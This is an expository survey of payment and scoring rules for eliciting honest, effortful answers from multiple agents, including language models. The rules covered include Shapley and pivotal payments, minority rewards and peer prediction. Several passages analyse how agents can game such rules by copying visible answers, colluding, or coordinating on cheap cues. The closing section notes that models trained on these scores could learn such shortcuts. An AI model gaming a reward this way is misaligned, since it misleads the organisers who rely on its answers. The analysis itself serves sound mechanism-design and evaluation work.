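*Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses Shapley values to guide negotiations over compensation between self-interested language models. With two agents, each one's value is the average of what it achieves alone and what it adds by joining the other. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) shows that once agents interact, a single number can't fully describe an agent's contribution, because the contribution depends on which other agents are present. The Shapley value is one way to average over those combinations of agents.

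Measuring an agent's contribution by removing it is difficult if the others have already read its answer. Suppose agent 1 finds a fact and agent 2 repeats it. If the organiser deletes only agent 1's message from the record, agent 1 seems to have contributed nothing. To measure its contribution, the organiser would have to rerun everything after that message with the message left out. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such reruns are expensive and unstable in large systems of language models. A model may also give a different answer in the rerun for reasons unrelated to the missing message.

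### Bonuses for correct minority answers

A simpler approach is to score a right answer higher when fewer agents gave it. The organiser only has to count the answers, rather than calculate what the aggregate would have been without each agent.

Hong, Page and Riolo (2012), in *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, tested this in a simulation where 101 agents each learned to predict whether an outcome would be good or bad. The outcome depended on several attributes, and each agent chose a few to look at, each at a cost. Under individual incentives, a correct agent earned 1. Under market incentives, it earned the number of agents divided by the number who were correct, so an agent that was correct alone earned 101 times as much as it would have if every agent were correct. In some runs, agents could also copy the prediction method of a more successful agent.

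With five equally important attributes, individual agents were right about 69 percent of the time in every version, but the majority's accuracy varied:

| Payment | Agents learn alone | Agents can copy methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each correct agent | 87.4% | 84.8% |
| More when fewer agents are correct | 96.4% | 95.4% |

Under individual incentives, agents earned no more from one attribute than from another, so they drifted at random and sometimes crowded onto a few attributes. Market incentives drew them back towards neglected ones. The reward scheme mattered more here than whether agents could copy. However, these agents copied ways of making predictions, not answers, so the result doesn't show what would happen if they could see each other's answers.

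The bonus helped much less when one attribute was more important than the others. An agent looking only at that attribute would be right 87.5 percent of the time. With market incentives and no copying, individual accuracy fell to 78.9 percent while the majority reached only 88.2 percent, even though the right mix of agents could have predicted every outcome. Hong and colleagues also tried a stronger bonus based on the square of the number of correct agents, but it did only slightly better.

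In *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, Mann and Helbing (2017) studied a similar model with up to 10,000 factors. Each agent voted according to one factor, and agents gradually imitated others that earned more. The new rule was the minority reward, which pays a correct agent only when fewer than half of all agents are correct.

With 10,000 factors, a fixed reward for every correct answer led nearly everyone to watch the single most important factor. When correct agents split a fixed total reward, agents ignored about 90 percent of the factors, and the group was right only about 65 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent if agents had been spread evenly without incentives. With the minority reward, agents spread themselves in proportion to each factor's importance, and the group was right almost every time. Changing the cutoff from half to 40 or 60 percent made the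 group less accurate.

Copying the majority never earns the minority reward, because the reward goes only to agents that are right when most are wrong. But this kind of reward works only if agents can't see each other's answers. In the bill example, a blind agent would earn the reward on 5.9 percent of questions by following its signal, compared with 2.5 percent by answering the opposite. If the agent could see that three of the other four had answered "pass", it could win only by answering "fail". It would do so even if its own signal were "pass", so its answer would tell the organiser nothing.

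Another problem is that agents stop earning rewards when the group is nearly always right. Mann and Helbing expect them to move on to unsolved questions, but agents in the simulation never had to decide whether to stay and keep the group accurate. Mann and Helbing call for experiments to find out how people would respond.

### A bonus for agents that answer in turn

When agents can see earlier answers, the bonus has to match the strength of the evidence in those answers. Splitting a fixed prize equally among the correct agents doesn't do this. Suppose three agents have followed their signals and answered "pass", and a fourth has a "fail" signal. The fourth agent believes "pass" is correct with probability 0.845. If we ignore agents that have yet to answer, a "pass" answer would win it a quarter of the prize if correct, for an expected share of 0.211. A "fail" answer would win the whole prize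 if correct, but its expected share is 0.155, so the agent copies the earlier answers.

Mann (2022), in *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition*, works out the bonus that would make agents follow their own signals. If an agent alone is right with probability q, the reward for a correct answer should shrink by the factor

Q = q / (1 − q)

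for each earlier agent that gave the same answer. With q = 0.7, Q is 7/3. The first correct "pass" earns 1, the second 3/7 and the third 9/49. Each earlier "pass" from an agent that followed its own signal multiplies the odds that the bill will pass by 7/3, and the smaller reward exactly offsets that. The agent's own signal then decides its answer.

In the five-agent example, this raises the majority's accuracy from 75.1 to 83.7 percent, while the average agent's accuracy falls from 72.7 to 70 percent. Agents also have more reason to investigate, because after one visible answer, a signal adds 0.12 to an agent's expected reward under Mann's rule but nothing under ordinary yes/no scoring. That gain falls as answers accumulate, to 0.013 after four identical ones. The organiser's total payout can't exceed Q / (Q − 1), or 1.75 in this example, however many agents answer.

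The organiser has to estimate q, but a rough estimate may do. In the bill example, all five agents keep following their signals under any factor between about 1.9 and 2.9, which corresponds to signals that are right 65 to 74 percent of the time. In Mann's model, where signals vary in strength, even a small bonus for unpopular answers made the group more accurate, while any bonus for popular ones made it less accurate. An organiser could therefore start with a small bonus for unpopular answers and raise it gradually. Mann's result depends on agents having independent signals that aren't systematically wrong, so it may not hold for language models that share their errors.

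A bonus that is too large makes agents contradict each other regardless of their signals. Suppose the reward is divided by ten for each earlier identical answer. After one "pass", an agent with a "pass" signal gives "pass" a probability of 0.845, but it answers "fail" because the expected reward is 0.155 for "fail" and only 0.085 for "pass".

Rewarding unusual answers regardless of whether they are right would have the same effect without any limit. An agent could earn the bonus by reading the screen and giving a different answer, which takes no more evidence than copying does. Mann gives the example of political pundits, who compete for attention but seldom make predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. An agent has a reason to investigate an unusual answer only if the bonus depends on whether that answer is right.

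### Fixed prizes and growing payments

Hong and colleagues' market incentives divide a fixed total among the correct agents. Payment is therefore zero-sum as long as at least one agent is right, and an agent that helps a peer find the right answer reduces its own share. Under marginal-contribution payments, the total can grow. In Conitzer's example, the group's improvement rises from 0.16 to 0.24 if agent 3 joins agent 1.

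But agent 1 may still lose when agent 3 joins. Because their evidence partly overlaps, agent 1's payment falls from 0.16 to 0.12 under the Shapley rule and to 0.08 under the pivotal rule. Under the sequential rule, agent 1 earns 0.16 either way if it comes first. Agents with complementary evidence, like the two who see one coin each, each gain from the other's report under the Shapley and pivotal rules. Payments that grow with the group's improvement therefore reduce rivalry most when agents know different things.

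Some designs combine the two kinds of payment. In *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022), a client posts its own forecast and offers a price for each unit of improvement. Sellers submit forecasts with wagers, and the market combines the forecasts, giving more weight to those with larger wagers. One part of each seller's payment rewards its contribution to the client's improvement, and the other depends on how well its forecast scored relative to the other sellers' forecasts. A copied forecast would score as well as the original in the second part.

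### Aggregates, noise, cost and collusion

Marginal-contribution payments reward new information only if the aggregate uses it. In Conitzer's example, all three agents would report 0.7 from their own evidence. If the organiser takes a simple average, the result is 0.7 with or without agent 3, so agent 3 earns nothing even though it is the only one with new evidence.

Averaging also removes the guarantee that an honest report earns the highest expected score. Suppose four agents know nothing and report 0.5, and a fifth believes the probability is 0.7. Under the pivotal rule, the fifth agent can expect to earn 0.014 by reporting 0.7, which moves the average to 0.54, and 0.030 by reporting 1, which moves it to 0.6. Conitzer's proofs assume that the organiser combines the evidence correctly, which requires knowing how the agents' evidence is related.

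Payments based on single outcomes are also very noisy. When all five agents in the bill example report their signals, the pivotal rule pays each an average of 0.017 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.113. The expected average payment would reach twice its standard error after about 190 questions, compared with about 84 for a blind agent's individual score, measured as a gain over the prior. Agents that dislike risk may prefer to report nothing, especially if they have to pay when the outcome goes against them.

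The payment of 0.017 is also less than the effort of getting a signal, which is 0.035. That isn't necessarily a flaw, because under the pivotal rule an agent expects to earn exactly what its evidence adds to the group's score. If the organiser sets the payment per unit to match the value it places on accuracy, agents will investigate when the extra evidence is worth the effort, given what the others are doing.

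The rules differ greatly in how much computation they need. With 20 agents, the sequential and pivotal rules each require 21 scores, including the score of the prior or of the full group. An exact Shapley calculation requires a score for every possible subset of agents, more than a million in total. Raja and colleagues note the same exponential growth in markets for data, where sellers' data sets may overlap. Averaging over a random sample of orders takes less computation but adds noise.

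Finally, the guarantees apply only to one agent deciding alone whether to be honest. Under the pivotal rule, agents 1 and 2 in Conitzer's case earn nothing when both report the same evidence. If agent 2 agrees to stay silent, agent 1 earns 0.08, which the two can split. The organiser then pays more, without any loss of accuracy.

Under the pivotal rule, two colluding accounts can even earn money without any evidence. Suppose an honest agent has reported "pass", which puts the aggregate at 0.7. One account then invents a "fail" signal and the other invents a "pass", and the organiser believes both. The two signals cancel out, so the aggregate stays at 0.7. Removing the false "fail" alone would move it to 0.845, and removing the false "pass" alone would move it to 0.5. Both values are worse than 0.7, so the accounts expect to earn 0.021 and 0.040. Under the sequential rule, one account loses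 exactly what the other gains, so the pair makes no profit.

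## Does peer prediction reward or punish copied answers?

Marginal-contribution payments, like every other score described so far, can't be calculated without knowing the truth. But the truth may become known too late to motivate anyone, or never. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives several examples of these and related problems. Many products have no objectively correct rating. How often a product breaks down is a fact, but only its owner may know it. A member of an admissions committee who can veto an applicant can always make the outcome match her rating by submitting a negative one.

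Peer prediction scores an agent's report against another agent's report. This gives agents a reason to be honest if they can't see each other's answers. But if an agent can see the answer that the organiser will score it against, copying that answer usually earns a higher score than honest work.

### Predicting a peer's report

Paying agents simply for agreeing would discourage honest minority opinions. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product satisfies 85 percent of buyers and a bad one 45 percent. A dissatisfied buyer should still think that the next buyer has a 54 percent chance of being satisfied. If she earns money for matching the next buyer's report, she will claim that she was satisfied, which Miller and colleagues liken to herding.

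Their method asks each buyer only about her own experience. From her report, the organiser calculates the chance that another buyer will report "satisfied", which is 71 percent if she says she was satisfied and 54 percent if she says she wasn't. The organiser then scores that prediction with a proper scoring rule, using the other buyer's actual report as the outcome. Under the logarithmic score, a dissatisfied buyer expects −0.69 if she tells the truth and −0.75 if she lies. She doesn't have to calculate anything, but the organiser has to know how buyers' experiences are related, for example from past ratings.

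In the bill example, a "pass" report implies a 58 percent chance that a blind peer will also report "pass". Under the quadratic score, an honest agent's expected score is 0.756 and a random guesser's is 0.744. The gap of 0.013 is small because a peer's signal is a noisy substitute for the truth. If the organiser treated the same reports as forecasts of 0.7 or 0.3 and scored them against the outcome, the gap would be 0.08. The organiser can make up for the smaller gap by multiplying the payments.

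Honesty is the best choice only if the other agents are honest. If every agent reports "pass" whatever its signal is, each scores 0.824. An agent that copies the peer it will be scored against also gets 0.824 every time.

Miller and colleagues also describe a version in which agents answer in turn and can see earlier reports. The organiser includes those reports in its prediction and scores each agent against the next one, whose report nobody has seen yet. Suppose agent 1 has reported "pass" and agent 3 will report its own signal. Agent 2's expected score is 0.761 if it investigates and reports honestly, and 0.753 if it copies agent 1. Copying scores slightly lower because the organiser already has agent 1's evidence, and the copy makes the organiser's prediction overconfident.

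But this protection fails if agent 3 is going to copy whatever agent 2 says, because agent 2 can then repeat "pass" and score 0.869. Agents that expect copying therefore have a reason to copy too. The last agent is also a problem because it has no successor to be scored against. Miller and colleagues suggest having the last few agents report simultaneously and scoring them against one another.

### Subtracting chance agreement

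An organiser often doesn't know how the agents' signals are related. According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), researchers have dealt with this by either asking the agents for the missing information or giving each agent several similar questions.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, take the second approach for yes/no questions. An agent earns 1 if it agrees with a peer on a question they both answered. The organiser then subtracts the rate at which their answers match across different questions, which shows how often they would agree by chance:

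reward = agreement on the same question − agreement across different questions

With signals that are correct 70 percent of the time, two agents that can't see each other's answers agree on the same bill 58 percent of the time. One agent's answer on one bill matches the other's answer on a different bill 50 percent of the time, so honest work earns the difference, 0.08 on average. (The last line of Dasgupta and Ghosh's calculation would give 0.04, because it omits a factor of 2.) Agents that always answer "pass" earn nothing, because their answers match on different bills as often as on the same bill.

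The reward rises with accuracy. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time earns 0.16 when paired with one that is right 70 percent of the time. But the reward shrinks when one outcome is much more common than the other. If only one bill in ten passes, two honest agents whose signals are right 70 percent of the time earn 0.029 each, so the organiser needs larger payments to motivate the same effort.

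With more than two possible answers, agents can still score higher by misreporting, even after chance agreement is subtracted. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, give the example of graders who mark essays from one to five. If one grader thinks an essay deserves a 1, a colleague is more likely than usual to give it a 1 or a 2, so the two could score higher by agreeing to report every 2 as a 1. In 325,523 peer assessments from online courses, the condition that rules out such merging held for about a third of the questions with three possible marks and for none of those with more than three.

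Shnayder and colleagues' correlated-agreement mechanism therefore counts two reports as a match whenever one makes the other more likely than usual. A 1 and a 2 count as a match, so graders gain nothing by merging them. They prove that no pair of strategies earns more than honest reporting, and that any strategy that ignores the evidence earns strictly less. An organiser who doesn't know which marks tend to go together can estimate this from the reports, given enough questions.

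### When an agent can see its peer's answers

Now suppose one of the two agents can see the other's answers.

| What the two agents do | Agreement on the same bill | Agreement across different bills | Reward for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report their own 0.7 signals | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Both always answer "pass" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both toss coins | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One reports its signal and the other copies | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
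| One tosses a coin and the other copies | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Both always know the right answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The copier earns 0.50, which is more than six times what an honest agent earns and the same as if both agents were always right. The copied agent also earns 0.50, so it has a reason to show its answers. It doesn't need evidence either, because it could earn the same by tossing a coin. Under the pivotal rule, by contrast, an agent loses its payment if it is copied.

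This doesn't contradict the proofs, because they don't allow for copying. In Shnayder and colleagues' model, an agent's report depends only on the signal it receives, whereas a copier's report depends on its peer's answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that agents don't know who else is answering their questions and so can't collude. Shnayder and colleagues also have each agent see the questions in a different random order, so that agents can't coordinate by position, such as by answering "pass" to every odd-numbered question. Neither condition stops agents from copying answers they can see.

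Choosing the peer at random after everyone has answered reduces the gain from copying but doesn't remove it. An agent that sees the blind answers of all four others and repeats the majority's will match a randomly chosen one of them 75 percent of the time, for a reward of 0.25.

The organiser could instead score the agent against a peer whose answers it has never seen. An agent that copies one blind agent then earns 0.08, the same as for honest work, and one that copies the majority answers of three blind agents earns 0.11. Hiding the peer's answers therefore removes the extra reward for predicting a known answer, but an agent that can see other answers still has no reason to find its own evidence.

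### Answers that are more common than expected

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, can work with a single question. Each agent gives its own answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln (actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. It scores above zero if it is more common than the group predicted. A separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

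In the bill example, an agent with a "pass" signal expects 58 percent of the others to answer "pass", while an agent with a "fail" signal expects only 42 percent. Each agent therefore expects the group to underestimate how common that agent's answer is. In a large group, if the bill is going to pass, 70 percent answer "pass", but the average prediction of that share is about 53 percent. A "pass" answer then scores 0.28 and a "fail" answer scores -0.43.

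This works because the agents' signals are independent given the truth. Suppose the agents predict the answers before seeing any, but half of them then copy an early, wrong "fail". "Fail" now makes up 65 percent of the answers against an average prediction of 46 percent, so it scores 0.34 and the right answer scores -0.41. If the agents had foreseen the copying, they would have predicted more "fail" answers, and "fail" would have scored lower. An answer scores zero if everyone gives it and everyone predicts that they all will.

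The method also needs a very large number of respondents. Dasgupta and Ghosh describe a later version for small groups, but note that agents can earn its maximum reward if they all give the same answer regardless of the evidence.

Prelec and colleagues later used the same idea to choose the group's answer. Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people say Florida, but experts know it is Maine and that most people will get it wrong. If 30 percent answer "Maine" when people predicted on average that 15 percent would, the method chooses Maine even though it is the minority answer. An organiser who paid for agreement would give the experts a reason to say "Florida".

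### Cheap cues

Agents who can't see one another's answers can also coordinate on something else they all see. Kong and Schoenebeck describe graders who can judge an essay by its quality, its writing or its length. Graders must read carefully to judge quality but can judge length at a glance. In the example, a grader judges quality correctly 70 percent of the time, writing 90 percent of the time and length every time. The writing is good in 80 percent of the good essays and 20 percent of the poor ones, and length is unrelated to quality.

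| What the graders' marks reflect | Reward for agreeing beyond chance | One grader right about quality | Majority of five right about quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.08 | 70% | 83.7% |
| Writing | 0.32 | 74% | 79.5% |
| Length | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

The least informative mark earns the highest reward. Judging the writing makes individual graders more accurate but their majority less accurate, as copying often does. When a well-written essay has a poor argument, nearly all the graders make the same mistake.

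Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that for some payment rules there are always situations in which every agent does better if they all report an effortless cue than if they all do the work. This holds for any rule that uses only the agents' reports and doesn't rely on knowing how their signals are distributed. Payments under such a rule don't depend on which signal the organiser wants. If the cue produces the same pattern of agreement as the real evidence, agents earn the same payment for reporting either, but only the evidence takes effort.

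The proof shows that the problem can always arise, but not how often it does. Gao and colleagues describe the experimental evidence as mixed. Participants reported truthfully in three studies but settled on uninformative answers in a fourth. Shnayder and colleagues note that one of the more encouraging studies had many possible answers, which makes it harder for participants to coordinate.

### Checking some answers against the truth

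Gao and colleagues propose dropping peer prediction when the organiser can check at least some answers. For example, a teaching assistant could mark a random sample of the essays. The organiser would reward students for agreeing with the assistant on those essays and give them a fixed reward for the rest.

Paying a fixed amount for unchecked bills can require far fewer checks than combining checks with peer prediction. Suppose agents can either investigate a bill, which takes effort worth 0.035, or all answer according to whether its number is odd or even. On a checked bill, the organiser rewards agreement with the truth beyond chance. This reward is worth 0.20 to an agent that investigates and nothing to one that uses the bill's number. If unchecked bills pay a fixed amount, agents will investigate once the organiser checks 17.5 percent of all bills, since 0.175 × 0.20 = 0.035.

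If the organiser uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's reward for unchecked bills, agents that use the bill number earn 0.50 per unchecked bill and honest agents earn 0.08. The organiser would then have to check about 73 percent of the bills before every agent earned more from honest work. Gao and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, the simpler scheme never needs more checks than one that combines checks with any of the peer-prediction methods they examined.

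Dasgupta and Ghosh are more pessimistic about checking, and say that organisers with a very large number of tasks can't check enough of them to motivate effort. They also prove that if each task has even a small chance of including a trustworthy agent, honest work becomes essentially the only stable outcome under their method. But their model doesn't include cues that agents can observe with little effort. Gao and colleagues assume that rewards are points that cost the organiser nothing, so they count only the cost of checking. They also report that a system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class.

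Random checks discourage agents from basing their answers on cues that are weakly related to the truth, such as the bill's number. They don't stop agents from copying a peer who answered without seeing others' answers, because that peer's answer is right as often as the agent's own signal. The organiser therefore also has to keep answers hidden.

### Paying for what visible answers don't already reveal

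If agents have to see one another's answers, the organiser can try to reward only agreement beyond what the visible answers would produce. Suppose an agent sees one blind peer's answer and is scored against a second blind peer, whose answers are hidden from it. The organiser groups the bills by the visible answer and calculates the chance-corrected reward within each group. Among the bills where the visible answer is "pass", a copier always says "pass" and earns nothing. An agent that reports its own signal agrees with the hidden peer 58 percent of the time, compared with 51.3 percent by chance, and earns the difference, 0.067.

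This gives the agent a reason to investigate, whereas under ordinary yes/no scoring against the truth, a second signal wouldn't raise its expected score. It also gives the agent a reason to report its own signal even when the visible answer is equally strong evidence, which the organiser needs for a majority vote. But the hidden peer has to answer honestly and without seeing other agents' answers, and the organiser has to know what each agent saw.

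Kong and Schoenebeck apply the same principle to cues that take little effort to check. They assume that better-informed agents know what less-informed ones would say. A careful grader would give her own mark and could also give the marks that someone would choose after looking only at the grammar or the length. The organiser pays for the information that her careful mark shares with another grader's, beyond what the superficial marks contain. This quantity, called conditional mutual information, is zero if the two reports are unrelated once the superficial marks are known.

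In the essay example, the organiser could compare only essays that are equally well written. Graders would then earn nothing for marks that reflect the writing and 0.051 for marks that reflect quality. In Kong and Schoenebeck's method, the organiser has to know which cues are superficial or learn this from many tasks. If nobody reports a cue, it still influences the marks, and graders continue to be paid for following it.

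### Language models and shared training

The errors that language models share because of their training could work like a cue of this kind.

Suppose two models each answer 70 percent of yes/no questions correctly, and their errors have a correlation of 0.42, which *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found for leading models from different companies. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the models agree on 75.6 percent of questions and each earn 0.256 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, about three times what two equally accurate but independent models would earn. An independent model that is right 90 percent of the time would earn only 0.16 when paired with either of them, so peer prediction would rank the most accurate of the three last.

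*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) found more encouraging results when it used peer prediction to score answers from three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, in 85 subjects. The only expert was Mistral 7B, a small model from another company. Larger models received higher scores, and the scores rose with accuracy across subjects. The models had not been trained to earn these scores, so the method may be useful for evaluating ordinary models.

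That result doesn't show whether the scores would stay reliable if participants copied each other. A model that isn't trying to earn a score has no reason to take shortcuts, but training on the scores could teach it to. All three participants also came from one model family. Their differences in size may have outweighed the effect of their shared errors, but shared errors could matter more among models of similar accuracy.

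The Bayesian truth serum has a related problem. It needs a large group, which an organiser can easily create by running thousands of copies of one model, but the copies' errors are far from independent. If the copies underestimate how often they will all make the same mistake, that mistake will be more common than predicted and will earn a high score.

Hiding the answers doesn't help, because the models already share the cue. An organiser could have a cheap model answer every question first and reward the others only for agreement that its answers don't explain. This would remove the reward for errors that the cheap model also makes, but not for errors that only the stronger models share. To find those errors, the organiser would still have to check some answers against the truth.
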